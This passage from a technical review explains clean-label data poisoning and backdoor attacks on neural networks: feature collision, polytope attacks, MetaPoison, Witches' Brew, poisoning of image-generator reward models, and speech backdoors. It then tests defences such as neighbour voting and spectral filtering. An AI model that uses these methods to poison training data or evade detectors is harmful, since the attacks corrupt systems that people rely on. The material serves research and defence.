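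The existing head would classify the poison as A, so retraining has to change the head to fit the poison's label. Suppose the new rule is "A only if the first feature exceeds the second by more than 2.5", which amounts to subtracting 5 from A's score.

| Example | Features | Old label | New label | Margin under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | (3, 1.2) | A | B | 0.49 |
| Target | (3, 1) | A | B | 0.35 |
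| Another ripe tomato | (5, 1) | A | A | 1.06 |
| Ordinary unripe tomato | (1, 3) | B | B | 3.18 |

The poison's first feature exceeds its second by 1.8, which is 0.7 short of the new threshold, so its margin is $0.7/\sqrt2 \approx 0.49$. The target is 0.2 away from the poison, which is less than this margin, so it gets the same label. The ripe tomato at (5, 1) keeps its correct label, so someone who tested the sorter on tomatoes like that one would find nothing wrong.

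The general condition follows from the definition of the feature margin. If $m(p)$ is the poison's margin after retraining, and the head has learned the poison's label, the target must get that label too whenever

$$\lVert h(t)-h(p)\rVert < m(p).$$

A target farther away than this can also change sides, depending on the direction in which the boundary moved. For example, a ripe tomato at (2, 0) is 1.56 from the poison and still becomes "unripe" under the new rule. With only two features, the boundary can hardly reach the target without also reclassifying other points like this one. It can turn in far more directions when there are thousands of features, so one point can change sides while almost all the others stay where they were.

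As with the altered photograph of the lime, the attack works because the feature-to-input claim fails and the feature-to-decision claim holds.

### Dogs and fish with frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They froze the whole extractor, which produces 2,048 features, and trained only a new head to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each animal plus one poison image. The test set had 698 dogs and 401 fish, after the researchers removed images that also appeared in the training set.

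Each of the 1,099 test images served as the target once, with its own poison and a newly trained head. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the poisoned heads gave the wrong animal a median probability of 99.6%. Overall accuracy, which was 99.5% without poisoning, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4. A drop of 0.2 points is about two of the 1,099 images, one of which would be the target itself.

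The search for a poison stopped when its features were within 3 units of the target's, or after a fixed number of steps. Shafahi and colleagues chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between the features of any two training images. The poisons looked the same as their bases. In a separate run, the researchers limited the change in each colour value to 2 out of 255, and the attack still succeeded every time.

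To check that the boundary had moved, they measured the angle between the weights of the clean head and those of the poisoned one. The angle averaged 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened in the first epoch. Some of this angle may have come from the random starting weights, since two clean heads can also differ when there are more weights than examples.

An earlier attack on the same task had a lower success rate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a statistical estimate of how changing one training example would affect a given prediction. They attacked each of 591 test images separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images for each test image changed the answer for 335 of them (57%). Altering two changed 77%, and altering ten changed all but one.

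Shafahi and colleagues' attack had a 100% success rate and Koh and Liang's had 57% on the same network and the same two animals, but under different conditions. Koh and Liang altered an image already in the training data, and allowed only changes that disappear when the colour values are rounded to whole numbers between 0 and 255. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and allowed larger changes. Feature matching alone therefore can't explain the difference in success rates.

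Koh and Liang's measurements also show that similar inputs can get quite different features. Their changes to the images were too small to see, and moved the pixel values by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The same changes moved the images' InceptionV3 features by about as much as the average distance measured in those features.

### More weights than examples

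Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. Their head had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. Each example sets one condition on the weights, and when there are fewer conditions than weights, some choice of weights can satisfy them all, as long as no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. This is rarely a problem in so many dimensions. The head could therefore always learn the poison's label, even if the surrounding images had a different one.

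This matters because a nearby poison is harmless if the head never learns its label. With many more examples than weights, training might leave the poison misclassified and the boundary where it was, so the target would keep its correct label. Koh and Liang also expected attacks to get harder with more training examples, because their attack relied on moving images in directions in which the other images hardly vary.

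The dog-and-fish heads fitted all their training images almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.00001. Even if that figure is an average and the poison accounted for all of it, the poison's loss was at most 0.018, so the head gave the poison's label a probability of at least 98%. A head that gives a training point's label such a high probability usually has its decision boundary some distance from that point, which helps to explain why the heads gave every target the same label as its poison.

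A further experiment added cats as a third class. The attack succeeded for all 100 randomly chosen targets, with 96.4% accuracy on clean test images. The attack therefore isn't limited to two classes, but overfitting remains a worry because the head now had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 examples, which gave it even more freedom to overfit than before.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that more training data would be enough to stop such attacks. Blum and colleagues study linear classifiers when the attacker may add only one correctly labelled example. One such classifier, the support vector machine, picks the boundary with the widest margin. They prove that it can need a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the number of features to leave only a small share of test inputs open to attack, even when the two classes are far apart. But this is a worst-case result,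 and real images may be much easier to defend than the data in the proof.

The proof also assumes that some linear rule labels every example correctly, including the poison, but no such rule exists when a dog and a fish have exactly the same features.

### When the features can change

In their other main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues let training change every layer. They used a small version of AlexNet that classified 74.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without poisoning. They added poisons to the data and trained the network for ten more epochs, starting from its trained weights.

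A single poison failed. In the paper's example, the target was an airplane and the base was a frog. Before retraining, the search had succeeded in making the poison's features overlap with the airplane's. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes had barely moved.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the early layers. The search had found a faint pattern that these layers turned into airplane-like features. Training on the altered frog with the label "frog" pushed the network to correct this flaw. Adversarial training works in much the same way.

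In the tomato sorter, the rule would stay the same and the poison would move from (3, 1.2) to, say, (1.2, 3). The poison is then 2.69 away from the target, which is more than its margin of 1.27, so its label no longer carries over to the target.

To stop training from separating the two images, the researchers made them harder to tell apart. They laid a faint copy of the target over each base before searching for the poison:

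$$b' = \gamma t + (1-\gamma)\,b.$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, a pixel that is 200 in the target and 100 in the base becomes 130, so the blended image is exactly 30% closer to the target in pixel values than the base was. The experiment also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base. To keep classifying the target as an airplane, the network would have to distinguish it from all 50 frogs at once.

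With 50 poisons, the network classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. There were only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The attack succeeded more often with more poisons and less often with a fainter overlay.

The attack's success also depended on the target. It succeeded 70% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random. Xu and colleagues later found a similar pattern with newer attacks, where test images whose predicted label wavered during clean training were easier targets. An average over random targets doesn't show this variation.

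To check whether the overlay alone was enough, Shafahi and colleagues left out one ingredient of the attack at a time. The attack failed without feature matching, without the overlay, and when all the poisons came from a single base. They show this for only one airplane, so we can't tell how often each ingredient is needed.

### A moved boundary and moved features

The experiments produced the same kind of error in two different ways:

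| Experiment | Boundary | Target's features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, one poison | Turned by 23° on average | Unchanged | Target misclassified in all 1,099 runs |
| All layers retrained, one poison | Almost unchanged | Stayed in the target's own class | Target still classified correctly |
| All layers retrained, 50 blended poisons | Almost unchanged | Moved into the base's class | Target misclassified in about 60% of trials |

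With frozen features, the distance between target and poison is fixed before training begins, so training can move only the boundary. When all layers are trained, that distance can change too. A single poison and its target moved apart, but 50 blended poisons pulled the target with them into the other class. In that case the boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree, so comparing the old and new heads would show almost no difference.

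The single poison's failure suggests that its closeness to the airplane depended on one particular set of weights rather than on the two images themselves, because a short period of training on one more frog removed that closeness. *MetaPoison* (2020) supports this with tests of feature-collision poisons on networks trained from random starting weights. None of the attacks succeeded, however many poisons were used. The poisons had been made to match the target in an existing network's features, and the new networks learned different features.

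This result is slightly more favorable to the feature-to-input claim than the frozen experiment. Retraining separated one deceptive pair that happened to be in the training data. That gives no reason to think other such pairs disappeared, and an attacker could presumably run the search again on the retrained network.

The blended poisons are also weaker evidence about the assumption than their success rate might suggest. Each contained a faint picture of the target, so the inputs were more alike in raw values than a frog and an airplane normally are. The input-to-feature claim would predict some closeness in features. The mistake was to infer the whole image's label from that partial likeness. The poisons in the frozen experiment contained no such picture, so that experiment is much clearer evidence that close features can belong to unrelated images.

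Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, raise two further doubts about the experiment with all layers. The experiment retrained the network on the same images it had first learned from, whereas people normally retrain a network because they have new data. The original attack also set no firm limit on the change to each image, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated it, one of the poisoned cats was unrecognisable and would hardly pass as correctly labelled. Their version of the attack succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 51% when training included randomly flipped and cropped images, as it usually does.

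Goldblum and colleagues consider feature collisions best suited to networks whose feature extractor stays frozen. A deceptive match then remains however long the head is trained. But the attacker has to find the match first, and in both of Shafahi's experiments the attacker could compute the features with the same network that the victim then trained.

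## Poisoning experiments on unknown networks, in common tests and on newer models

Someone who posts an altered photograph online often won't know which network will learn from it. Two images with nearly the same features in one network may have quite different features in another, so the 100% success rate of the dog-and-fish experiment could fail to hold for other networks.

### Matching features in several networks at once

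To match a target in an extractor with 2,048 features, the search must bring 2,048 numbers close to the target's, and each number depends on that extractor's weights. A second network, trained from different random starting weights, computes different numbers from the same image, and the search doesn't control them.

One remedy is to match the target's features in many networks and hope that the match extends to the unknown one. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested this. Each added network imposes hundreds or thousands of further conditions on the poison image, and the search often met them by making the target visible in it. When the target was a fish and the bases were photographs of hooks, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another, which a person checking the labels would notice. This mildly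 supports the feature-to-input claim. As with the metamers made from several networks, it seems harder to match a target's features in many networks than in one without making the image look like the target.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues then dropped the requirement that any single poison be close to the target. Their convex polytope attack uses several poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and asks only that some weighted average of their features equal the target's:

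$$h(t)=\sum_j c_j\,h(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

The target then lies in the poisons' convex hull, the same construction that Yousefzadeh used for training images. A linear head that gives all the poisons one label must give that label to everything between them. To prove it, let $g(h)=w\cdot h+\beta$ be the score for the poisons' class minus the score for some other class. If the head has learned the poisons' label, $g(h(p_j))>0$ for every $j$, and so

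$$g(h(t))=w\cdot\sum_j c_j h(p_j)+\beta\sum_j c_j=\sum_j c_j\,g(h(p_j))>0.$$

The same holds for every other class, so the target gets the poisons' label. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons. The attack would fail against a head with that boundary.

In the tomato sorter, suppose two altered photographs of unripe tomatoes have features (2, 0) and (4, 2). Their average is (3, 1), which matches the features of the ripe target. Although each photograph is 1.41 away from the target, any linear head that classifies both as unripe must also classify the target as unripe. A single poison at (3, 1.2) is only 0.2 away but doesn't guarantee this. For example, a head that classifies a tomato as unripe if the second feature exceeds 1.1, and ripe otherwise, would classify the poison as unripe and the target as ripe.

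With five poisons the hull has at most four dimensions, so in an unfamiliar network with hundreds of features the target will practically never lie exactly inside it, but it only needs to be close enough. Because $g$ is linear, every point of the hull has a feature margin at least as large as the smallest margin among the poisons, and the target gets the poisons' label if its distance from the hull is less than that smallest margin. The hull is never farther from the target than the nearest poison is, and it is usually closer, which leaves more room for differences between networks.

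In the experiments, which used CIFAR-10, the victim trained a new head on 500 images, including five poisoned ships, and the target was one of 50 frogs. The attacker had 18 networks of six designs. The victim networks were newly trained and used those six designs and two that the attacker didn't have. Plain feature matching never succeeded more than half the time, while surrounding the target succeeded about half the time or more against most victims. When the victim retrained every layer, surrounding the target in the last hidden layer almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once worked more than 60% of the time against newly trained networks of designs the attacker had, but rarely against GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the attacker's networks.

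A later version, Bullseye Polytope, puts the target at the plain average of the poisons. Goldblum and colleagues say its creators had noticed targets that were far from the centre of the polytope, where attacks tended to fail.

In these attacks, no poison's features need to be close to the target's, so a search for the target's nearest neighbours might return only genuine frogs. The attacks still work only if similar inputs can get very different features, since each poison's features have to move a long way while the picture hardly changes.

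### Attacks that work without a match

Other attacks don't use feature distance. *MetaPoison* simulates the victim's training and adjusts the poisons so that, two training steps later, the network is more likely to give the target the wrong label. It does this on 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts them from new random weights, so that the poisons don't depend on one set of weights.

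In the setting where Shafahi and colleagues had needed 50 poisons and a faint overlay of the target, *MetaPoison* reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and no overlay. The poisons' features didn't coincide with the target's or even lie among those of the target's class, but retraining still moved the target across the boundary. Against networks trained from random weights, where feature matching had failed completely, poisoning 1% of the images succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes.

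One variant is especially clear evidence against feature matching as the cause. The attacker altered images of birds, correctly labelled "bird", so that the network would fail to recognise a particular bird. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, this worked every time, and the same attack on airplanes worked 95% of the time. If the poisons had shared the target's features, they would have made the network more certain that the target was a bird.

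The later Witches' Brew attack takes less compute and works on a simpler principle. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_p$ be the gradient for the poisons with their correct label, and $g_t$ the gradient for the target with the wrong label that the attacker wants. A step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the target's loss for that wrong label by about $-\eta\,g_t\cdot g_p$. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the correctly labeled poisons also trains the network to give the target the wrong label. Goldblum and colleagues credit this method with the first targeted poisoning of a network trained on ImageNet from scratch.

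The formula also indicates when features matter. Let $q$ be the probabilities from the softmax and $y$ a list with a 1 for the wanted label and 0 elsewhere. For the head's weights alone, and for a single poison,

$$g_t\cdot g_p=\big[(q_t-y)\cdot(q_p-y)\big]\,\big[h(t)\cdot h(p)\big].$$

If the extractor is frozen, only the last layer trains, so a poison affects the target through the dot product of their features (apart from its effect through the biases). The poison doesn't have to be close to the target for this product to be large. A poison at (6, 2) is 3.16 away from a target at (3, 1), but their dot product is 20, twice that of an exact copy of the target. When all layers train, changes to the earlier layers' weights also affect the target, and the poisons can move it across the decision boundary without resembling it in the last hidden layer.

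Poisoning therefore depends less on the similarity assumption than the first experiments suggested. An extractor that fully satisfied the feature-to-input claim would stop the frog from passing as an airplane, but there is little reason to expect it to stop *MetaPoison*, so the success of *MetaPoison* is not evidence against the claim.

### The attacks under equal conditions

It is hard to compare these success rates, because each team chose its own networks, classes and limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the attacks in one framework, with 100 trials for most tests and randomly chosen images and classes. (The original polytope study had used 50 trials per experiment, all on frogs and ships.)

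They first recreated the original polytope experiment and got 88% success. When training included random flips and crops, this fell to 19%. On a network of a different design from the attacker's, the feature-matching and polytope attacks both succeeded less than 20% of the time. Feature matching also depended on the exact target image, and when the victim's network saw the target as a mirror image, success fell to 7%. People would call the two pictures the same, but their features evidently differed enough for the mirrored one to escape. (These poisons carried a faint overlay of the unflipped target, which may explain part of the drop.)

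The common test then set the same rules for everyone. No colour value could change by more than 8 out of 255, whereas the polytope study had allowed 25.5. For the frozen tests on CIFAR-10, the extractor was trained on a different collection, and the head was trained on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. For training from scratch, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 images. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection with more classes, the attacker could alter 250 images.

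| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, known frozen extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown frozen extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known frozen extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown frozen extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
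| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

The lowest success rates may reflect ordinary classification errors rather than the attacks. With ten classes, a network that is 94% accurate puts, on average, about 0.7% of test images into any given wrong class, which is as often as the polytope attack succeeded on networks trained from scratch.

With a known, frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% and 100% of the time under tight limits, so the main finding of the dog-and-fish experiment holds up well. The finding doesn't extend to unknown extractors, where no attack succeeded much more than 10% of the time. But the attacker had only one network to work with, so the test doesn't cover the strategy of surrounding the target in 18 networks at once.

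The 44% for Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet is surprising, because the victim's features didn't exist when the attacker made the poisons. Attacker and victim used the same network design, so perhaps some of the arrangement of features recurs from one training run to the next. In only 25 trials, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and Witches' Brew 8 times. That difference could easily be chance, but the gap between these two and the older feature attacks, which had one success and none, is probably real.

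### Reward models for image generators

Work since 2025 has moved to systems closer to those now in use, many of which contain a frozen, public feature extractor. For example, after an image generator has learned to generate images from text, developers often refine it with human preferences. People choose the better of two images for the same prompt, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the generator to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is typically a frozen encoder such as CLIP with a small trainable network on top.

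Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned this stage. The attacker picks an ordinary trigger phrase, such as "old", and an unrelated concept, such as eyeglasses, then submits pairs of images for people to compare. One is a good picture for the prompt, without eyeglasses, altered so that its features match those of a picture with eyeglasses. The other is a worse picture. People honestly prefer the first, so the reward model learns to favour the features of eyeglasses when the prompt contains "old". In a blind test with 120 pairs and three judges per pair, people chose the altered image 92% of the time and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images as odd.

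Duan and colleagues added poisoned pairs to a set of about 45,000 comparisons, at a rate of 2%. Across six goals and two kinds of reward model, the clean models scored the image with the concept higher in 8% to 56% of pairs, and the poisoned models did so in 88% to 100%. The effect was largest when each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255. The feature match stopped improving at about the same point, so the match seems to be the cause.

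The generators followed the reward models in most cases. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the concept appeared in 65% to 93% of images for five of the goals, compared with 2% to 9% before. The sixth goal, cats in anime style, reached only 2%. The clean generator had drawn no such cat in 256 attempts, and a reward can't reinforce something that never appears. (The study's highest figure, 96.88%, comes from a training method that has no separate reward model. There the poisons matched features in the generator's own image encoder.)

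The attacker needs full access to the encoder, which is realistic for public encoders, and a way to get images into the comparison process, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. But the attacker no longer needs to know one exact test image, because the attack targets a concept, and the mirror-image problem that made the earlier attack fail doesn't arise.

### Speech recognisers

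*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends feature matching to sound. It is a backdoor attack, so the attacker must also alter the recording that the trained system later classifies. A neural network hides a faint tone in recordings of one class, such as one spoken command. The attacker then alters recordings of a second class, without changing their labels, until their features approach those of the recordings with the tone. A network trained on these recordings tends to assign any recording with the tone to the second class.

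With 0.8% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 88.09% of the time on a set of 35 spoken commands, averaged over four networks. Accuracy on ordinary recordings hardly changed. Poisons made with one network still worked 77% to 84% of the time on a network of another design, far better than image attacks did in the common test. One reason may be that a hidden tone chosen by the attacker is easier to link to a class than an untouched photograph. The success rate rose from 0.89% after one step of the matching search to 83.45% after 100, so the tone has little effect without the match.

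The match can't be exact, however, because the search also rewards altered recordings that the attacker's network still assigns to their own class. If that network classifies the recording with the tone correctly, the features of the two recordings must stay at least a feature margin apart. Removing that reward lowered success on one network from 88% to 75%.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the training data and influence training but can't directly modify the victim network's design or weights. The search needs the features that some network computes for each recording. The figures warrant some caution because, on another set of commands, the stated average is 90.12% but the four values behind it average 87.66%.

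### Poisons as near-copies

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers a theory of why closeness makes poisons effective. It replaces the network with kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the training examples and gives more weight to similar ones. The similarity of two points at a distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where the length $\ell$ sets how far an example's influence reaches. If $m$ poisons with the label value $y$ sit almost on top of one another, at a distance $r$ from the test point, they shift its prediction by

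$$\Delta f = y\,e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\,\frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the training set and the penalty on complicated solutions. With $c=10$, ten poisons have half of the greatest possible effect and 90 have nine tenths. Distance matters more. At $r=0.1\ell$ the exponential factor is 0.995, at $r=\ell$ it is 0.61, and at $r=3\ell$ it is only 0.01.

Some detectors measure the steepness of the prediction around the test point, which is $|\Delta f|\,r/\ell^2$. Moving the poisons from $r = \ell$ to $r = 0.1\ell$ makes them about 1.6 times as effective but reduces the steepness to a sixth. Near-copies of the test point are therefore the most effective poisons and the hardest for these detectors to find.

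To check whether near-copies occur in practice, Granziol trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The average features of clean images from the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the average for the attacker's chosen class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. However, the poisoned images had wrong labels and a visible mark, and the attacker did nothing to match features. Training brought the features together, much as neural collapse would predict for any images that share a label. The measurement supports the theory's account of a successful attack, but it provides little evidence about whether unrelated images have similar features beforehand.

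A penalty on steepness, similar in effect to adversarial training, weakened the attack. With 2% of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate was 6.6% under a strong penalty, compared with 82.1% under a weaker one, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long raised the success rate back up to 70.7%. Granziol argues that the penalty protects the network by lengthening $\ell$, which would make it harder for poisons to count as near-copies. That seems backwards, since a larger $\ell$ makes $r/\ell$ smaller.

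### Outside the laboratory

In a survey of 28 organisations cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues, companies feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The real cases that Goldblum and colleagues mention are much cruder than the attacks described here. In some, people manipulated commercial spam filters. In another, users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to write abuse by sending it ordinary messages. None of these studies reports a feature-matching attack on a system in use by anyone other than researchers. That is weak evidence of safety, because the victim of a targeted attack may never notice it.

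The closest thing to a field test comes from tools that people use to protect their photographs from face recognition. Fawkes uses feature collisions to alter a person's photographs so that a system trained on them can't match them with unaltered ones. According to Goldblum and colleagues, it later proved ineffective against real systems. LowKey, a similar tool that prepares each image on several networks and with more data, did evade commercial systems. *MetaPoison* also attacked a commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its network and training method from the user. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded a little more than 15% of the time.

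An outsider who wants an unknown network to misclassify one particular photograph is therefore unlikely to succeed, at least with the attacks tested so far. Success is much more likely against a system that uses a public, frozen encoder and trains on data from strangers, because the attacker can download the encoder and check whether the features match before submitting anything.

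## Tests of feature distance as a detector of poisoned data and unfamiliar inputs

A defender can compute the same feature distances as an attacker. In a feature-collision attack, the altered frog image still looks like a frog and is labelled as one, but the images around it in feature space are labelled as airplanes. Several defences delete training examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels. These defences also depend on the similarity assumption, because a disagreement is suspicious only if ordinary examples usually have the same label as their neighbours.

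### A vote among neighbours

The simplest defence of this kind is Deep k-NN, which *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* introduced in 2019. The defender works through the training set like this:

1. Compute the features of every example with an existing extractor.
2. For each example, find the $k$ nearest other examples by Euclidean distance and count their labels.
3. Delete the example if its own label isn't the most common one among them.

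Suppose $k=5$, and the altered frog's five nearest neighbours are four airplanes and one frog. The majority label is "airplane", so the defender deletes the picture. The defender keeps an ordinary frog whose neighbours are four frogs and a deer.

When $k$ is small, an attacker can win the vote by adding enough poisons. If $k$ is 5 and 50 poisons surround one airplane, each poison's five nearest neighbours may be other poisons, all labelled "frog". When $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so the 2019 paper recommends a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. A much larger $k$ includes whole neighbouring classes, and the vote then removes many clean examples.

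In the first tests, on CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 poisons in 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Against 102 sets of five convex polytope poisons, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after this filtering. A polytope attack doesn't need any single poison to be close to the target, but the poisoned ships were still among frogs in feature space, so the vote flagged them.

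The polytope attacks were also fragile. Deleting a random tenth of the images stopped 33% of the attacks, not far from the 41% chance of deleting at least one of five poisoned images. The test conditions favoured the defence, because the feature extractors were trained only on clean data.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results when they retested Deep k-NN in *SAGE*. With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 on average, depending on the attack. It found more when the attacker could change the pixels more. For Bullseye Polytope, the count rose from 65 to 219 as the limit on changes to each colour value rose from 8 to 22 out of 255. This is probably because a tight limit leaves many poisons' features inside their own class, where the neighbours share their label. Deep k-NN found the fewest poisons for Witches' Brew, an attack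 that doesn't match features.

Even so, the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials after this filtering, compared with 15% to 100% without it. The filter may not account for all of this difference. In the Witches' Brew tests, the networks trained on filtered data were about five percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones, although the filter had deleted only about 200 to 240 of the 50,000 images. Deleting so few images shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the two groups of networks probably differed in some other way too, which could also have weakened the attack.

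### Odd groups within a class

Three other well-known defences look for a group of examples that differs from the rest of its class, without using the neighbours' labels. They mainly target backdoor attacks. A network with a backdoor classifies ordinary cat images by how cats look and poisoned images by the attacker's trigger, so the label "cat" covers two kinds of example.

Activation clustering takes the last-hidden-layer features of all examples with one label, splits them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and flags the smaller group as poisoned. But the algorithm also splits a clean class in two, perhaps into close-up faces of cats and cats seen from a distance. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a poisoned group from a harmless one to avoid discarding many clean images.

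Spectral signatures replace the two groups with a single direction. For one class, let $\mu$ be the average feature vector and $v$ the direction, of length one, in which the features vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. Suppose that 90 clean examples have values near 0 along $v$ and ten poisons have values near 10. The average is 1, so the clean examples score about 1 and the poisons about 81. The method depends on the poisons causing the greatest variation. If the clean examples vary more in some other direction, $v$ will point that way and the poisons may get ordinary scores.

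SPECTRE tries to correct this. It estimates the average and the usual variation of the class with robust statistics, which a minority of corrupted examples can't shift far. It then rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. If clean examples typically vary by 100 along one direction and by 1 along another, a shift of 10 along the second is hard to notice before whitening. Afterward, the shift is ten times the normal variation in any direction. SPECTRE then scores the examples along the directions that stand out and removes those with the highest scores.

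### Features fitted to the suspect labels

A defender often takes the features from a network trained on the suspect data. This is circular, because training on a dog labelled "cat" pushes the network to give the dog the features of a cat. If training succeeds, the dog's neighbours in feature space are cats, and its label matches theirs.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this matters. They used FLIP, a label-only backdoor attack, which changes some training labels but no images. FLIP first trains networks on data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change. It then looks for label changes on the clean images that would make a new network's weights change in a similar way. A network trained with those labels responds to a trigger that never appeared in its training images.

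FLIP changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, or 3%. A ResNet-32 trained on the altered data classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the images contained the trigger, a faint wave pattern. In a second version of the attack, it classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points.

Dey and Islam then checked the labels with a neighbour test much like Deep k-NN's. An image's suspicion score is the share of its 20 nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, that have a different label. They changed only the features, not the images, labels or test.

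They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one. Suppose two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean examples score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The poisoned example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

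The table also gives the average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking. For each poison, it takes the share of poisons among examples ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. A random order would score about 0.03 here.

| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs to cats | Average precision, dogs to cats | Average precision, trucks to deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
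| Frozen DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The ResNet-32 trained on correct labels is a control. It isn't a usable defence, since anyone who has the correct labels has nothing to check. It does better than DINOv2, so a small network trained on labels can have good features for this purpose. The same network does worse when trained on the same images with poisoned labels, so those labels must be spoiling its features.

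This result limits what a good neighbour search can show about a network. The 1,500 images were unaltered photographs, and whether they resembled their neighbours in feature space depended on their assigned labels. In the poisoned network, the same error can produce both a shared label and nearby features.

DINOv2's advantage doesn't extend to defences that ignore labels. When Dey and Islam applied activation clustering to DINOv2's features instead of the poisoned network's, its AUROC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 to 0.122, far worse than guessing. The poisoned network had learned the trigger, so its features separated the mislabelled dogs from the real cats. The two groups that clustering found in DINOv2's features were unrelated to the attack, because DINOv2 had not learned the trigger.

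An independent encoder also may not help a neighbour vote detect feature collisions. If a frog image is altered to match an airplane's features in one network, the match would probably disappear in an unrelated encoder, as most such matches did in the tests by Sabour and colleagues. The frog would then lie among other frogs and pass the vote. Features that never depended on the labels are best for finding wrong labels, but they may miss a feature collision because it may be visible only in the network it targets.

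Dey and Islam report the complete swap for only two pairs of classes, on one collection of images, with one type of victim network and one working trigger. DINOv2 was also pretrained on web images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and a vote among an image's neighbours in its feature space identifies the correct CIFAR-10 class 96.3% of the time. Medical scans or satellite images might not group so neatly by class, and Dey and Islam didn't test any.

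### Layers before the last

The last hidden layer may be a poor choice for detection even when the defender has only the poisoned network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2024) compared ordinary inputs of the attacker's chosen class with inputs carrying a trigger, by measuring in each layer the cosine similarity between an input's features and the average features of that class.

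The features of ordinary and triggered inputs grew less similar through much of the network. In the later layers, ordinary inputs moved towards the class average first. Triggered inputs followed once the network had responded to the trigger, and the gap was widest just before that. In one traffic-sign network, the two kinds had become similar again by the end of the feature extractor, as expected if the head is to give both the same label.

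Their detector finds the layer where ordinary inputs make their biggest jump towards the class average. It adds up the similarities in that layer and the two before it, and flags a new input whose total is unusually low. They compared it with activation clustering, averaging over six attacks:

| Detector and images | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 31.8% |
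| Three selected layers, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| Activation clustering, traffic signs | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| Three selected layers, traffic signs | 100% | 5.9% |

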